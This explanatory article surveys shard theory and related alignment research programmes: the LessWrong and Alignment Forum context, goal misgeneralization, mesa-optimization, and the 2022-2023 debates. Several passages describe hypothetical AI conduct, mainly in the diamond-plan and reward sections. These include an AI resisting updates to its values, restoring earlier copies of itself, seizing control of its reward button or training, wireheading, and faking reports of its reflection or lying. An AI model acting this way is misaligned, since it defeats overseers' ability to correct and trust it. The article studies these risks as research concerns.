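# Shard theory, activation steering and developmental interpretability as independent alignment research programmes

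## Alignment research outside laboratories and universities

Shard theory, activation steering and developmental interpretability are three research programmes in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. All three took shape in the early 2020s, largely on public internet forums and in small nonprofits. Shard theory is an account of how reinforcement forms values in people and perhaps in machines. Its main series of posts dates from 2022, and it has remained an informal theory. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to the numbers the model computes as it runs. Laboratories and universities now also use it as an ordinary research technique. Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a model during training. The nonprofit Timaeus led this work, and its founders and researchers have joined a much larger nonprofit,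 Resolution, which made its funding public in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines alignment research as work on building systems that carry out human intentions without harmful side effects, and on keeping those systems under human control. The institute worries that methods adequate for current models may fail on more capable ones, partly because developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line.

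### How a system learns, and how it can learn the wrong goal

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic, and its activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. In a network that sorts email, the weights determine how heavily the word "lottery" counts towards classifying a message as spam, and they are the same for every message. The activations change with the message, so one might be high for an email about a lottery and near zero for a note from a colleague.

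Developers choose a loss function, a formula for how badly the network did on its examples, and use gradient descent to lower the loss step by step, rather than setting the weights by hand. This is like tuning a guitar string by listening for how far off the note is and in which direction, turning the peg a little, and listening again. A large network has billions of weights, and calculus gives the direction to adjust all of them at once. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L(w) points in the direction the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

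Reinforcement learning suits tasks where people can score a result but can't supply the right answer. A dog can't be told what "sit" means, so it tries things and gets a biscuit after some of them. The biscuit corresponds to reward, a number that the training process computes for behaviour and uses to adjust the weights of a policy. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an agent's observations into probabilities of actions. Credit assignment is the part of learning that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens. It can go wrong in dogs too, since a dog given a biscuit for sitting may connect it with the trainer's raised hand instead.

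Suppose a dog earns a biscuit by fetching a slipper that always lies by the front door. When the owner leaves the slipper upstairs, the dog runs to the front door. It can still find its way around the house, but it has learned a different goal from the one its owner intended. Nobody could have told the two goals apart while the slipper lay by the door. Machine learning researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they call its first empirical demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

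The researchers trained agents on simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. In a maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept heading for that corner when the cheese was moved. A third agent, which had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way.

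Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. The maze agent needed more variation. It kept using location as a stand-in for cheese until the cheese could appear across quite a large region near the corner.

All of these experiments infer a goal from behaviour, and other goals could fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though further tests favoured "move right". The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues propose also relies on behaviour. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and the path it takes, τ, is on average more probable for an agent pursuing some reward function than for a device that pursues nothing (p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds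 the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

Incompetence and a wrong goal need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with an internal model of its surroundings. A more accurate model would probably make the system more competent. But if the system also misjudges what is worth pursuing, the same improvement could make it better at getting the wrong thing.

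### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about how to reason better. His essays there attracted many people interested in AI, which the LessWrong FAQ gives as one reason that a large share of the site's posts are about AI.

Members write posts, and other members comment on them. An author can arrange posts into a sequence, an ordered set that builds a longer argument. *Shard Theory* (2022) is a sequence of twelve posts by Quintin Pope, Alex Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith. About three times a week, the moderators pick a post to send to a mailing list. The list had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, so an unknown writer can reach a fair number of readers.

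LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Readers can cast ordinary or strong votes, and users with more karma have more voting power, so a post's score is usually higher than the number of people who voted on it. The site asks users to vote up what they want to see more of. Karma therefore measures interest, weighted towards established members, and a high score is weak evidence that a claim is true. By July 2022 the site was trying out a separate vote for agreement, on comments only, and it holds an annual review of older posts. Posts in the shard theory sequence range from 48 to 378 karma. Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" has the highest score and drew 127 comments.

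The team behind LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for a smaller group. The two sites share a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can take part. The Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. To become a member, a person needs several existing members to be excited about their work; a job in the field is not enough. At first, non-members could reach the Forum only by having a LessWrong post promoted. Since August 2021 they have also been able to submit posts directly, and the Alignment Forum's *AF Non Member Submission Success* says they will get a decision within three days. The post is public on LessWrong while they wait.

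### What "independent" meant

The Forum's founders thought immediate publication, ratings from many readers and easy linking would serve the field better than journals and conferences, because the field was "pre-paradigmatic". Its researchers did not yet agree on what the central problems were or how to attack them. Wentworth (2021) argued in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that a researcher in such a field has to spend a lot of effort explaining why a problem matters and why a given tool might help, often by informal argument, and that LessWrong suited that kind of writing.

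Posting also helped people get funding. Wentworth considered the Long-Term Future Fund the best grantmaker for this sort of work. According to a rough model he relayed from one of its managers, successful applicants usually showed a real understanding of the problem in their application or public writing, or had a reference from someone the managers trusted. He expected newcomers to rely mainly on their public writing, typically LessWrong posts.

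"Independent" meant self-employed, but Wentworth also used it in a broader sense, to mean choosing one's own research agenda. He had quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018, received his first grant about a year later, and expected to earn about $90,000 in the year he wrote. A grant application took him roughly a day, and he heard back in about a month.

Some independent researchers struggled to get funding. One commenter under Wentworth's post took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 while keeping an ordinary industry job. His first original ideas turned out to be bad, and he blogged about different ones for a year or so. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected him, but he received a grant from another source months later. In *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher*, a researcher whose grant application had failed describes signing up to deliver food to cover the rent.

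Another commenter argued that research without a supervisor goes more slowly, and that alignment researchers ought to be turning their subject into a normal academic field, in which outsiders can measure quality. A third warned that good new ideas might get little response on the forums, whose regulars tend to prefer certain sub-problems and styles of work. That warning seems fair. Promotion and karma both depend on existing users, so newcomers who were free to post could still be ignored.

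The three programmes were independent only in a loose sense. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, when the main shard theory post appeared, according to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. Daniel Murfet, the central figure in bringing singular learning theory (the mathematics behind developmental interpretability) to alignment, was a university mathematician who later gave up a tenured position to direct research at Timaeus.

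Funding also makes the division between company and outside research less clear. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, an AISI fund, to support work outside the leading companies. Resolution considered joining a laboratory but decided against it because its founders wanted to be free to warn the public if alignment proved too hard, and because they thought safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. As a group, the three programmes are independent only in the sense that their founders chose their own questions and argued for them on the forums.

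### One objective, two alignment problems

Much of the earlier writing on alignment pictured an advanced AI as a maximizer, a system that scores possible outcomes by a single objective and acts to get the highest score. On this picture, small errors in the objective are dangerous. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, they will cut calls short, and a far more capable maximizer would find far stranger ways to raise its score. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes a standard of success that its author took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Yudkowsky, which is an AI whose values people would be happy to see optimized more or less "arbitrarily hard". The essay rejects that standard as the wrong one to focus on.

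*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) adapted the picture to machine learning. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. Gradient descent might also produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for below, as "meta" is for above).

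The base objective is the loss or reward that guides training, and the mesa-objective is the one the trained network uses to choose its outputs. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match the programmers' intended goal, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An objective that rewarded reaching something red would give the same scores throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for either. The base objective no longer affects what the agent does once training is over. The paper's other illustration is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people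 who may decide not to have children.

Inner misalignment is close to goal misgeneralization but is a stronger claim about a network. Langosco and colleagues could diagnose goal misgeneralization in their CoinRun agent from its behaviour, whereas a mesa-objective is a fact about a network's internal workings, and a network may not have one. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) examines the conditions under which mesa-optimizers would arise, allows that developers might be able to prevent them, and acknowledges in a footnote that its link between internal search and coherent objectives needs more study.

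The division nonetheless suggests writing a loss function that captures what people want to a very high degree, training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care about that objective and nothing else. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) calls this a prevalent strategy and summarizes Turner's case against it, which is that every step introduces either a serious but avoidable difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. In the post itself, Turner argues that an objective safe for a clever agent to optimize directly may be harder to find than a solution to the whole alignment problem. He also argues that a loss function doesn't have to express what people want, because its purpose is to shape the computations inside a network, and the resulting network might not have a single objective.

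## What shard theory claimed in 2022

Turner published his case against the search for a perfect objective in December 2022, in the last post of the shard theory sequence. In the posts from July to October, he and his co-authors had already set out their alternative view, that reinforcement builds up many separate influences on an agent's decisions, each of which matters only in some situations. They called these influences shards and argued that a person's values consist of them.

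Turner wrote or co-wrote all but one of the posts that Pope and colleagues collected in the sequence, and Pope wrote the other alone. *The heritability of human values* (2022) describes Pope as a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University.

Some of shard theory's claims are about people, and others are about trained AI systems. The claims about people have to fit what scientists know about brains and behaviour. The claims about AI systems are predictions that rest partly on the assumption that a network in training learns much as a brain does.

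### The baby and the juice

Pope and Turner's main post, "The shard theory of human values", appeared in early September 2022. It draws on neuroscience for the ideas that the brain learns from reward and by predicting what it will sense next. Pope and Turner add that the cortex, where most sophisticated thinking happens, starts out with roughly random connections. In their account, the genome supplies the learning process and some simple reward circuits, and the brain learns the rest from experience.

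Suppose a baby flails its arms beside a pouch of juice and happens to get some in its mouth. A crude built-in circuit detects the sugar and produces reward. It responds to a taste and has no access to concepts such as juice, pouches or parents. Credit assignment then strengthens the computations that led up to the reward. *Shard Theory: An Overview*, a summary from the MATS mentorship programme that appeared in August 2022, gives the same example with a lollipop. It suggests that the brain might strengthen whatever it computed in the last 30 seconds but was not already computing just before that.

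Such a rule sometimes credits irrelevant actions, such as a kick the baby made while reaching for the pouch. But only reaching keeps leading to juice, so over many episodes reaching gains strength and the kick survives as a tic at most. The baby is now more likely to reach for a pouch when it sees one. This learned tendency is a simple "juice shard", which has very little effect when no pouch is in view.

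Meanwhile the baby gets better at predicting its surroundings and develops what Pope and Turner call a world model, which comes to include the fact that a pouch still exists when the baby is facing the other way. The juice shard can now respond to the thought of juice as well as the sight of it, and the baby can consider a plan such as turning round and crawling. Pope and Turner say the juice shard "bids" for plans that the world model predicts will lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that won't. Bidding here means raising or lowering the probability that the baby carries out a plan.

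A juice shard that uses plans will get juice in more situations than one that only reacts to a visible pouch. Because it leads to reward more often, credit assignment strengthens it more often. Over the years, shards that plan become more influential than reflex-like ones. The older child wants juice, as represented in the child's world model, and doesn't necessarily want the reward signal that produced that desire.

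Friendship could develop in the same way. In the example CHAI chose for its notice of the post, a friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke.

Adults have many shards, which can conflict. One example in the overview is a student who turns down a prestigious law school because she expects it to make her more egotistical. Her choice would be puzzling if she had one fixed set of preferences, because the money it could bring would help with most of her goals. According to shard theory, her other values steer her away from a place where rewards would strengthen her egotism. Many people avoid heroin for a similar reason, although they know how powerfully it would activate their reward circuits. When someone stays away from bars but drinks heavily once a glass is on the table, different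 shards control their behaviour in the two contexts.

The overview also proposes an explanation of moral philosophy. Each of a person's shards strongly favours certain choices in familiar situations, and moral reflection is a search for one rule that satisfies all the shards in those situations. What that rule implies in unfamiliar situations is then largely accidental, which may be why moral theories that agree about ordinary cases can differ greatly about strange ones.

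These explanations are plausible, but they account for behaviour that was already known, and a flexible theory can explain known behaviour too easily. The overview also acknowledges a gap. As people age, they get better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and with no new reward or punishment. A crude reward circuit that cannot read a person's improved understanding should not be able to cause this improvement.

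### What the genome can specify

In the juice story, the genome only has to detect sugar. Turner argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (July 2022) that the genome could hardly do much more. He compared it to a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but before training the developer does not know where in the network the concept will be or what form it will take. So the developer cannot write a program in advance that finds the concept and counts the trees the AI believes exist.

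The idea of death poses the same problem, because people learn it and its location in the brain probably varies from one person to the next. Turner infers that the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Nor, he concludes, can it specify circuits that detect thoughts of family, of someone's high status or of cheating on a partner. It can specify a detector for cute faces, however, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places.

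Turner cites people who are blind from birth as evidence against the reply that concepts might form in similar places in everyone's brain, where a genetic circuit could find them. Their brains organize their functions very differently. If caring about others depended on a circuit that checked a fixed location for thoughts of people, blind people should lack whatever that circuit contributes, and Turner doesn't think they do.

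His argument allows for substantial genetic influence, since genes can affect how quickly parts of the brain learn, what they attend to and which sensations count as rewards. A commenter gave the example of the fear of snakes, which researchers once thought was inborn. More recent work suggests that the visual system pays extra attention to snake-like shapes, which makes the fear easier to learn. Other readers objected that a rough inborn detector might be enough to locate a learned concept early in development, as seems to happen when young animals imprint on a parent.

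Turner first put the chance that the genome can directly access thoughts of this kind at under 4%, then at about 8%, and by the end of August 2022 at 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, after the discovery of gradient routing, a technique for controlling which parts of a network learn what. If developers can influence where a concept forms, evolution may have found a way to do so too. The argument still makes it hard to see how genes could specify values in detail, but it no longer gives much reason to rule out a few direct connections.

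### Childhood instead of evolution

If simple reward circuits and ordinary learning produce human values, childhood is a working example of the process alignment researchers want to understand. Pope and Turner argued that the field had neglected this evidence. Humans are the only general intelligences known to acquire human-compatible values, and billions have done so. Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

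Many alignment researchers, including Hubinger and colleagues, had instead compared training to evolution. Pope rejected this comparison in "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment". Pope argued that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, by changing the genomes that set up people's learning processes and reward circuits. Each person's values then developed through a lifetime of learning. Gradient descent directly changes the weights of the network whose behaviour developers care about, so it resembles that learning more than it resembles evolution.

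The human case looks more worrying when people are judged against genetic fitness, where they clearly learned the wrong goal, than when they are judged against their own reward circuits. People are misaligned with those circuits too, but often in ways they are glad of. A parent who loves a child and has no interest in heroin has acquired a value from reward without becoming devoted to reward. Pope thought that researchers could learn more by studying how that happens than by reasoning from evolution, and that lessons from evolution would be mostly redundant once they understood the learning process.

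He seems right that lifetime learning is the closer match, though it still isn't very close. A child's reward circuits evolved over a long time, and developers who choose their own rewards have no comparable set to copy. Some values may also be easier for a brain to learn than for an artificial network. Turner acknowledged this difference when he applied the theory to machines, and said it was a question for experiments.

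### What reward does to a trained system

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (25 July 2022), Turner makes the sequence's central argument about machines, that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents that mainly want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. The extreme case is wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal.

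Turner imagines a developer who presses a button to give an AI reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. During training, the AI's network is processing trash, bins and ways of moving its arm, and the reward builds on this processing. The AI later learns what the button does and could press it itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because its training has made it act on thoughts about trash. He suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", since "reward" suggests something the agent must enjoy.

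REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner's argument covers, illustrates this kind of update. Suppose a policy gives each action a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, π(a) = e^(z_a) / Σ e^(z_b), where the sum runs over all actions. If the policy takes action a and receives reward R, REINFORCE raises the score of a by ηR(1 − π(a)) and lowers the score of every other action b by ηRπ(b), where η is the learning rate.

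With two equally likely actions, a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the score of the chosen action rises by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the other score falls by 0.25. If both scores started at zero, the probability of the chosen action rises from 0.50 to e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25), or about 0.62.

The example can be extended with a third action that would bring a reward of 100 but has a probability of only 0.001, with the other two sharing the rest equally. The reward of 100 doesn't enter the calculation unless the policy tries the third action. One rewarded try of either common action lowers the third action's probability to about 0.00097.

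So a reward doesn't affect this policy until the policy takes the action that earns it. That supports Turner's point about the button, but it depends heavily on the action going untried. Trying the third action once would raise its score by almost 50, and the policy would choose it almost every time afterwards. If the action's probability stayed at 0.001, the policy would have about a 37% chance of missing it in 1,000 choices, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of missing it in 10,000. For the argument to hold over a long training run, the action has to be extremely rare, or the agent has to avoid it.

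The calculation also doesn't show why a policy takes an action. One AI might bin the trash because it detects trash, and another because it expects a reward, and both would get the same update of 0.25. Turner is betting that the thoughts about trash come first and that training strengthens them. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this because it isn't true in general of this family of algorithms, writing instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A September 2023 note limited the post to "model-free" methods, which learn from actions they have tried without using a model to plan ahead.

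Reinforcement learning textbooks seem to contradict Turner, because they contain proofs that some algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of the value of every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, a reward of 100 ten steps away is worth 100 × 0.9^10, or about 35, while a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth only 10. The agent therefore heads for the distant reward even though it has never reached it before.

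Turner gives the example of cocaine on the other side of the world. A person who learned by value iteration would travel to get it, but real learning plainly doesn't produce this behaviour. The proofs assume the algorithm takes every situation into account, whereas a real agent has to learn from what it tries, and would soon destroy itself if it tried everything.

Another objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should select agents that want reward. Turner answers that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it, as red doors do in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. Turner also cites evolution as a counterexample. Although Pope rejects the evolution analogy, one exception is enough to refute a general rule.

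Pope adds that a clever agent with other values would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the agent care more about pressing it and less about trash. In a footnote, however, he says the agent would probably want to control the button to stop anyone else from changing its values. If he is right, wireheading is less likely, but a struggle for control over training remains a danger.

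Turner did not rule out reward optimizers. He expected capable agents to care about reward as a weaker, secondary value, and he thought most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He allowed that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward would be what the tasks had in common. He also said he had not analysed what happens when developers start from a pretrained language model. Such a model could have learned about reward and training before its first reinforcement update, which makes it less safe to assume that thoughts about the task come before thoughts about reward.

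### Partial success and many proxies

The overview applies the rest of the juice story to machines. A simple agent should come to value many of the things that tend to accompany reward, rather than reward itself or a single random proxy. Researchers studying the CoinRun agent would therefore look for several influences on its behaviour instead of asking whether it "really" wanted the coin or the wall. As a simple agent became more capable, its shards would start to bargain with one another.

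This view of imperfect training is more hopeful than one in which a maximizer pursues a slightly wrong objective to the limit. If an AI acquired some human values along with many strange ones, the human values would still influence what it did. The overview argued that even a small share of influence over the future would be worth a great deal. But that share depends on bargaining among the shards, and nothing in the theory guarantees that the weaker ones keep theirs. The overview also said that the attempt to build such a theory would probably fail, as most do, but argued that its rivals had little support either.

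### Turner's plan for an AI that values diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (October 2022), Turner described how developers might train an AI to care about diamonds and to keep caring about them as it becomes very capable. Diamonds stand in for human values, which are much harder to define. The AI only has to make a lot of diamonds; Turner thought it would be extremely hard to train one that makes as many as possible. In his scenario the AI kills everyone, which he allows because the exercise tests only whether developers can give an AI a value they have chosen.

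The AI first learns to predict images, text and other data, which should give it a concept of a diamond. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom approach diamonds because they want them. Reinforcement learning then begins, with reward for approaching a diamond. Since the network already has the concept, Turner expects that the easiest change for training to make is something like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it".

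The AI might instead learn to approach gems, or anything shiny. The developers therefore replace the diamond with a sapphire, a few chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the AI for approaching those. This serves the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues' agents differed widely in how much variety they needed, so it is hard to say how many substitutes the diamond plan would require. Turner wants this stage to come early, before the AI is sophisticated enough to understand that it is in training and behave well just to protect some other value.

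Next, the developers make the AI more ambitious. They reward it for preferring a 50% chance of five diamonds, an average of 2.5, to a guaranteed two. They also set it harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, always with a diamond at the end. The AI will also acquire shards for winning games, gaining power, pleasing people and getting reward. Turner expects the diamond shard to become the strongest because diamonds are present in every rewarded episode.

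Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to predict how further updates would change it. An update that made it care less about diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so the diamond shard bids against any plan that allows such an update. The AI might keep copies of itself and restore an earlier one if its values shifted. Finally, its shards settle their remaining conflicts. One shard may favor looking at a nearby diamond when leaving would secure a hundred distant ones. Collecting the hundred first and looking afterwards can serve both shards better, so the AI reorganizes itself around a consistent set of preferences.

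The AI would defend a value equally well if the developers had instilled it by mistake. They would have to get the diamond shard right before the AI could defend it, and they would need a way to check that they had. Turner hoped that interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally, would provide one.

He called the details made up and said many would turn out to be wrong. His list of open questions begins with whether shard theory is broadly right, and includes what happens to a value when the AI's picture of the world changes. For example, an AI that thinks it is a robot may want to be near diamonds, but it is unclear what "near" would mean to it after it discovers it runs on a collection of servers.

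Turner conceded more in his replies under *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critique by Nate Soares. He agreed that the plan would need a lot of training data, and that a main way he expected the plan to fail was that the diamond shard would not form properly. He thought fairly simple measures would probably solve that problem. He also thought researchers could study the problem in existing networks because it arises early in training, and in 2023 his group began with a network that looks for cheese in a maze.

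## How shard theory was received, 2022 to 2023

Soares published his critique in October 2022, about three months after the first posts in the sequence. By the end of the year, shard theory had also drawn a critique from an evolutionary psychologist, a list of ways it might fail as an alignment plan, and two attempts to separate its claims. CHAI posted a notice about shard theory on its website on 14 October, and AXRP released a long interview with Pope in June 2023.

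The forum helped the theory spread this quickly. "Shard" was easy to remember, and new posts kept bringing the subject back to readers, who voted and argued in the comments. People also discussed it in person. Lawrence Chan, who posts as LawrenceC, thanks the researcher Thomas Kwa for the conversation that inspired *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (December 2022), and he talked to Turner several times about it. A LessWrong review of the main shard theory post gives similar reasons for the theory's success, and adds that shards had become so popular that people probably had to know the basics to follow discussions.

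### Soares on intelligence and reflection

Soares thought Turner's diamond plan would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. If the developers added tasks that required real thinking, he expected the rewards to also strengthen goals that had little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

Turner replied that his plan already included such tasks. He also suggested how an agent that began by imitating people could later outperform them. Human experts often know which factors to look at, such as a patient's weight, but misjudge how much each should count, so simple statistical formulas can beat them. Reinforcement might improve an imitator in a similar way, by changing when it uses the skills it already has. This reasonably answers the charge that the agent would never learn to think, but a smarter agent would still have more goals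 competing with diamonds.

Soares's argument about reflection is harder to answer. A system that examines its own values has to resolve conflicts between them, and small differences in how it does so could have large effects. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant victims or less about nearby ones. The stronger feeling doesn't always determine the outcome. A person who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may decide the unease is justified.

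Turner answered with an argument from his original plan, that the diamond shard would bid against adopting values that led to fewer diamonds. That seems right, but it assumes the diamond shard is already in charge when the agent starts to reorganize itself. Turner called Soares's general worry "live and legit".

A commenter described how the diamond shard might fail to shape an agent's final values. Many people feel an urge to eat ice cream when they see it, but few would decide on reflection that eating it is morally valuable. Shards involved in planning, such as one for doing science or gaining power, might have much more influence over an agent's final values than shards that work like urges. Another commenter suggested training the AI's reflection too, by rewarding it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. But an AI that understood its training could report that conclusion without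 holding it. A third reader worried that agents that seemed better might just be better at lying.

Readers also applied the argument to humans. One asked whether people would stop having children as they became smarter, merely because evolution had given them a jumble of drives. Another replied that richer and better-educated people do tend to have fewer children, and that fertility below replacement leads towards no descendants over enough generations.

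Soares's last complaint was that the plan didn't address MIRI's problem of how to build an AI that definitely optimizes one simple thing. Turner had never meant to solve it, and said so in a note he added to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* in December. He compared his plan to advising someone to use deep learning for image recognition, which is good advice even from a person who can't say how the network will work. But developers can test an image classifier on labelled pictures, and they have no such test for what an AI will value once it is much smarter than they are. Another critic asked how anyone would learn that values form reliably before having to depend on it.

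Neither Soares nor Turner had an experiment that could settle the matter. Soares gave good reasons not to rely on the plan, but he didn't show that it would fail.

### Miller on heritability

Later that month, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory came too close to a "blank slate" view of the mind, in which people learn nearly all their values. He cited many twin studies. One analysis of 2,748 papers, covering more than 14 million twin pairs, found an average heritability of 49% across thousands of traits. Miller put the heritability of political values at about 40%.

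Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that genetic differences account for. The formula is h² = V_G / V_P, where V_P is the trait's total variance and V_G is the part due to genetic differences. If scores on a test of conservatism have a variance of 100, and genetic differences account for 40 of it, the heritability is 0.4. This doesn't mean that 40% of anyone's conservatism comes from genes, or show how genes affect the trait. Genes are the reason people have two legs, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero, because most people with fewer lost them through accidents or illness.

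The theory's defenders could therefore accept Miller's figures. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable, though he doubted that the genome contains any mathematics. Genes might instead act through the settings of the learning process, such as how nerve cells are first connected. In their reply to Miller, the authors guessed that genes explain about 50% of the variation in a typical trait, values included. They said that shard theory was about how genes influence values and did not predict any particular heritability.

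Miller also argued that if genes only set up a few reward circuits before birth, their influence should fade as people gain experience, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Steven Byrnes, whose work on learning in the brain had strongly influenced shard theory, did not find this rise surprising. A child whose genes make authoritarian ideas appealing may never hear them at home, but by adulthood she has met more people and read more books, so she has had more chances to find ideas that suit her.

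Miller thought the argument that genes can't locate a learned concept, such as death, was partly a failure of imagination, since genes build hands even though nobody can read the design of a hand from the genome. By then Turner agreed with him about most of the biology, including that evolution had shaped people to avoid death. He denied only that genes could specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death.

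Shard theory is compatible with almost any level of heritability, so heritability figures neither refute nor support it. The reward circuits that the original account called "crude" may also be more complex than that word suggests. Byrnes thought that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. If human values depend on many finely tuned genetic settings, developers may need to reproduce some of them, but nobody knew how closely.

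### Whether training selects for wanting reward

Chan returned to an objection Turner had tried to answer in July, that training favours agents that pursue reward. Chan argued that as developers train an AI on more kinds of tasks, a substitute for reward, such as going right in CoinRun, is less likely to match reward on all of them. An agent that pursues an imperfect substitute loses reward on some tasks, so training should push it towards pursuing a representation of reward itself.

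A defender of shard theory replied in the comments with Turner's point that training can't reinforce a behaviour the agent never tries. If a glitch in the game StarCraft gave a million points for a sequence of 300 precise actions, even an agent that got each action right with probability 0.9 would complete the sequence only about once in 53 trillion attempts (0.9^300 ≈ 1.9 × 10^−14).

The same commenter suggested that an agent may explore less as it settles into strategies that work. If the chance of trying a rare action starts at 0.001 and falls by 1% with each choice, the probability of ever trying it stays below 0.001 / (1 − 0.99), or 10%, however long training lasts.

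Chan expected developers to fix many of these exploration problems, for example by having AIs imitate people first or by rewarding curiosity. Leon Lang, whose *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* appeared by mid-January 2023, saw a risk in curiosity. He imagined a capable AI that learns where its reward is stored and becomes curious about what would happen if it changed the number. The scenario requires eight conditions to hold at once, but he found each reasonable enough to take the danger seriously. But a commenter suggested that developers might keep an AI away from its reward signal until it understood enough to avoid the signal by itself, as many people avoid addictive drugs.

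The defender of shard theory estimated a chance of about 2–5% that agents would end up making decisions primarily on the basis of something very close to reward, but made a large concession by giving about 60% to agents wanting reward for its own sake at least somewhat. Both sides now expected agents to want reward to some degree, and they disagreed mostly about how strong that desire would be compared with everything else an agent wanted. Chan liked researcher Rohin Shah's comparison, in which treating reward as the agent's goal is like Newtonian mechanics and treating it as a chisel that shapes the agent is like general relativity. Newton's theory is less accurate but good enough for most purposes. In 2023 it was still unclear whether the simpler picture was good enough for advanced AI, and researchers later tested parts of it on language models.

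### Old ideas under new names

The LessWrong review that praised the theory's reach also argued that most of its true claims were old. They had already appeared in work on multi-agent models of the mind and on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make its predictions come true. The reviewer considered the original claims mostly confused, including the one that the genome can't access human values. (Turner himself later became much less sure of that one.)

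Other readers also recognized the ideas. Under Chan's post, one commenter pointed out that his earlier series on "subagents" had described parts of the mind making competing bids, with reinforcement learning helping to decide which bid wins. Chan apologized for not having reviewed that work. Another reader found a close match in a book's account of lampreys, jawless fish with simple brains. Different brain regions bid for actions such as fleeing or building a nest, and the region with the strongest bid controls the muscles. The reader took this as evidence that shard theory was right, because its developers seemed to have reached the same idea independently.

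Pope and Turner acknowledged that they had taken an enormous amount from Byrnes, but thought they had added something on how shards bargain and how moral reflection works. They thought most shards optimize only in the sense that a thermostat does, and they did not see shards as small agents with their own models of the world.

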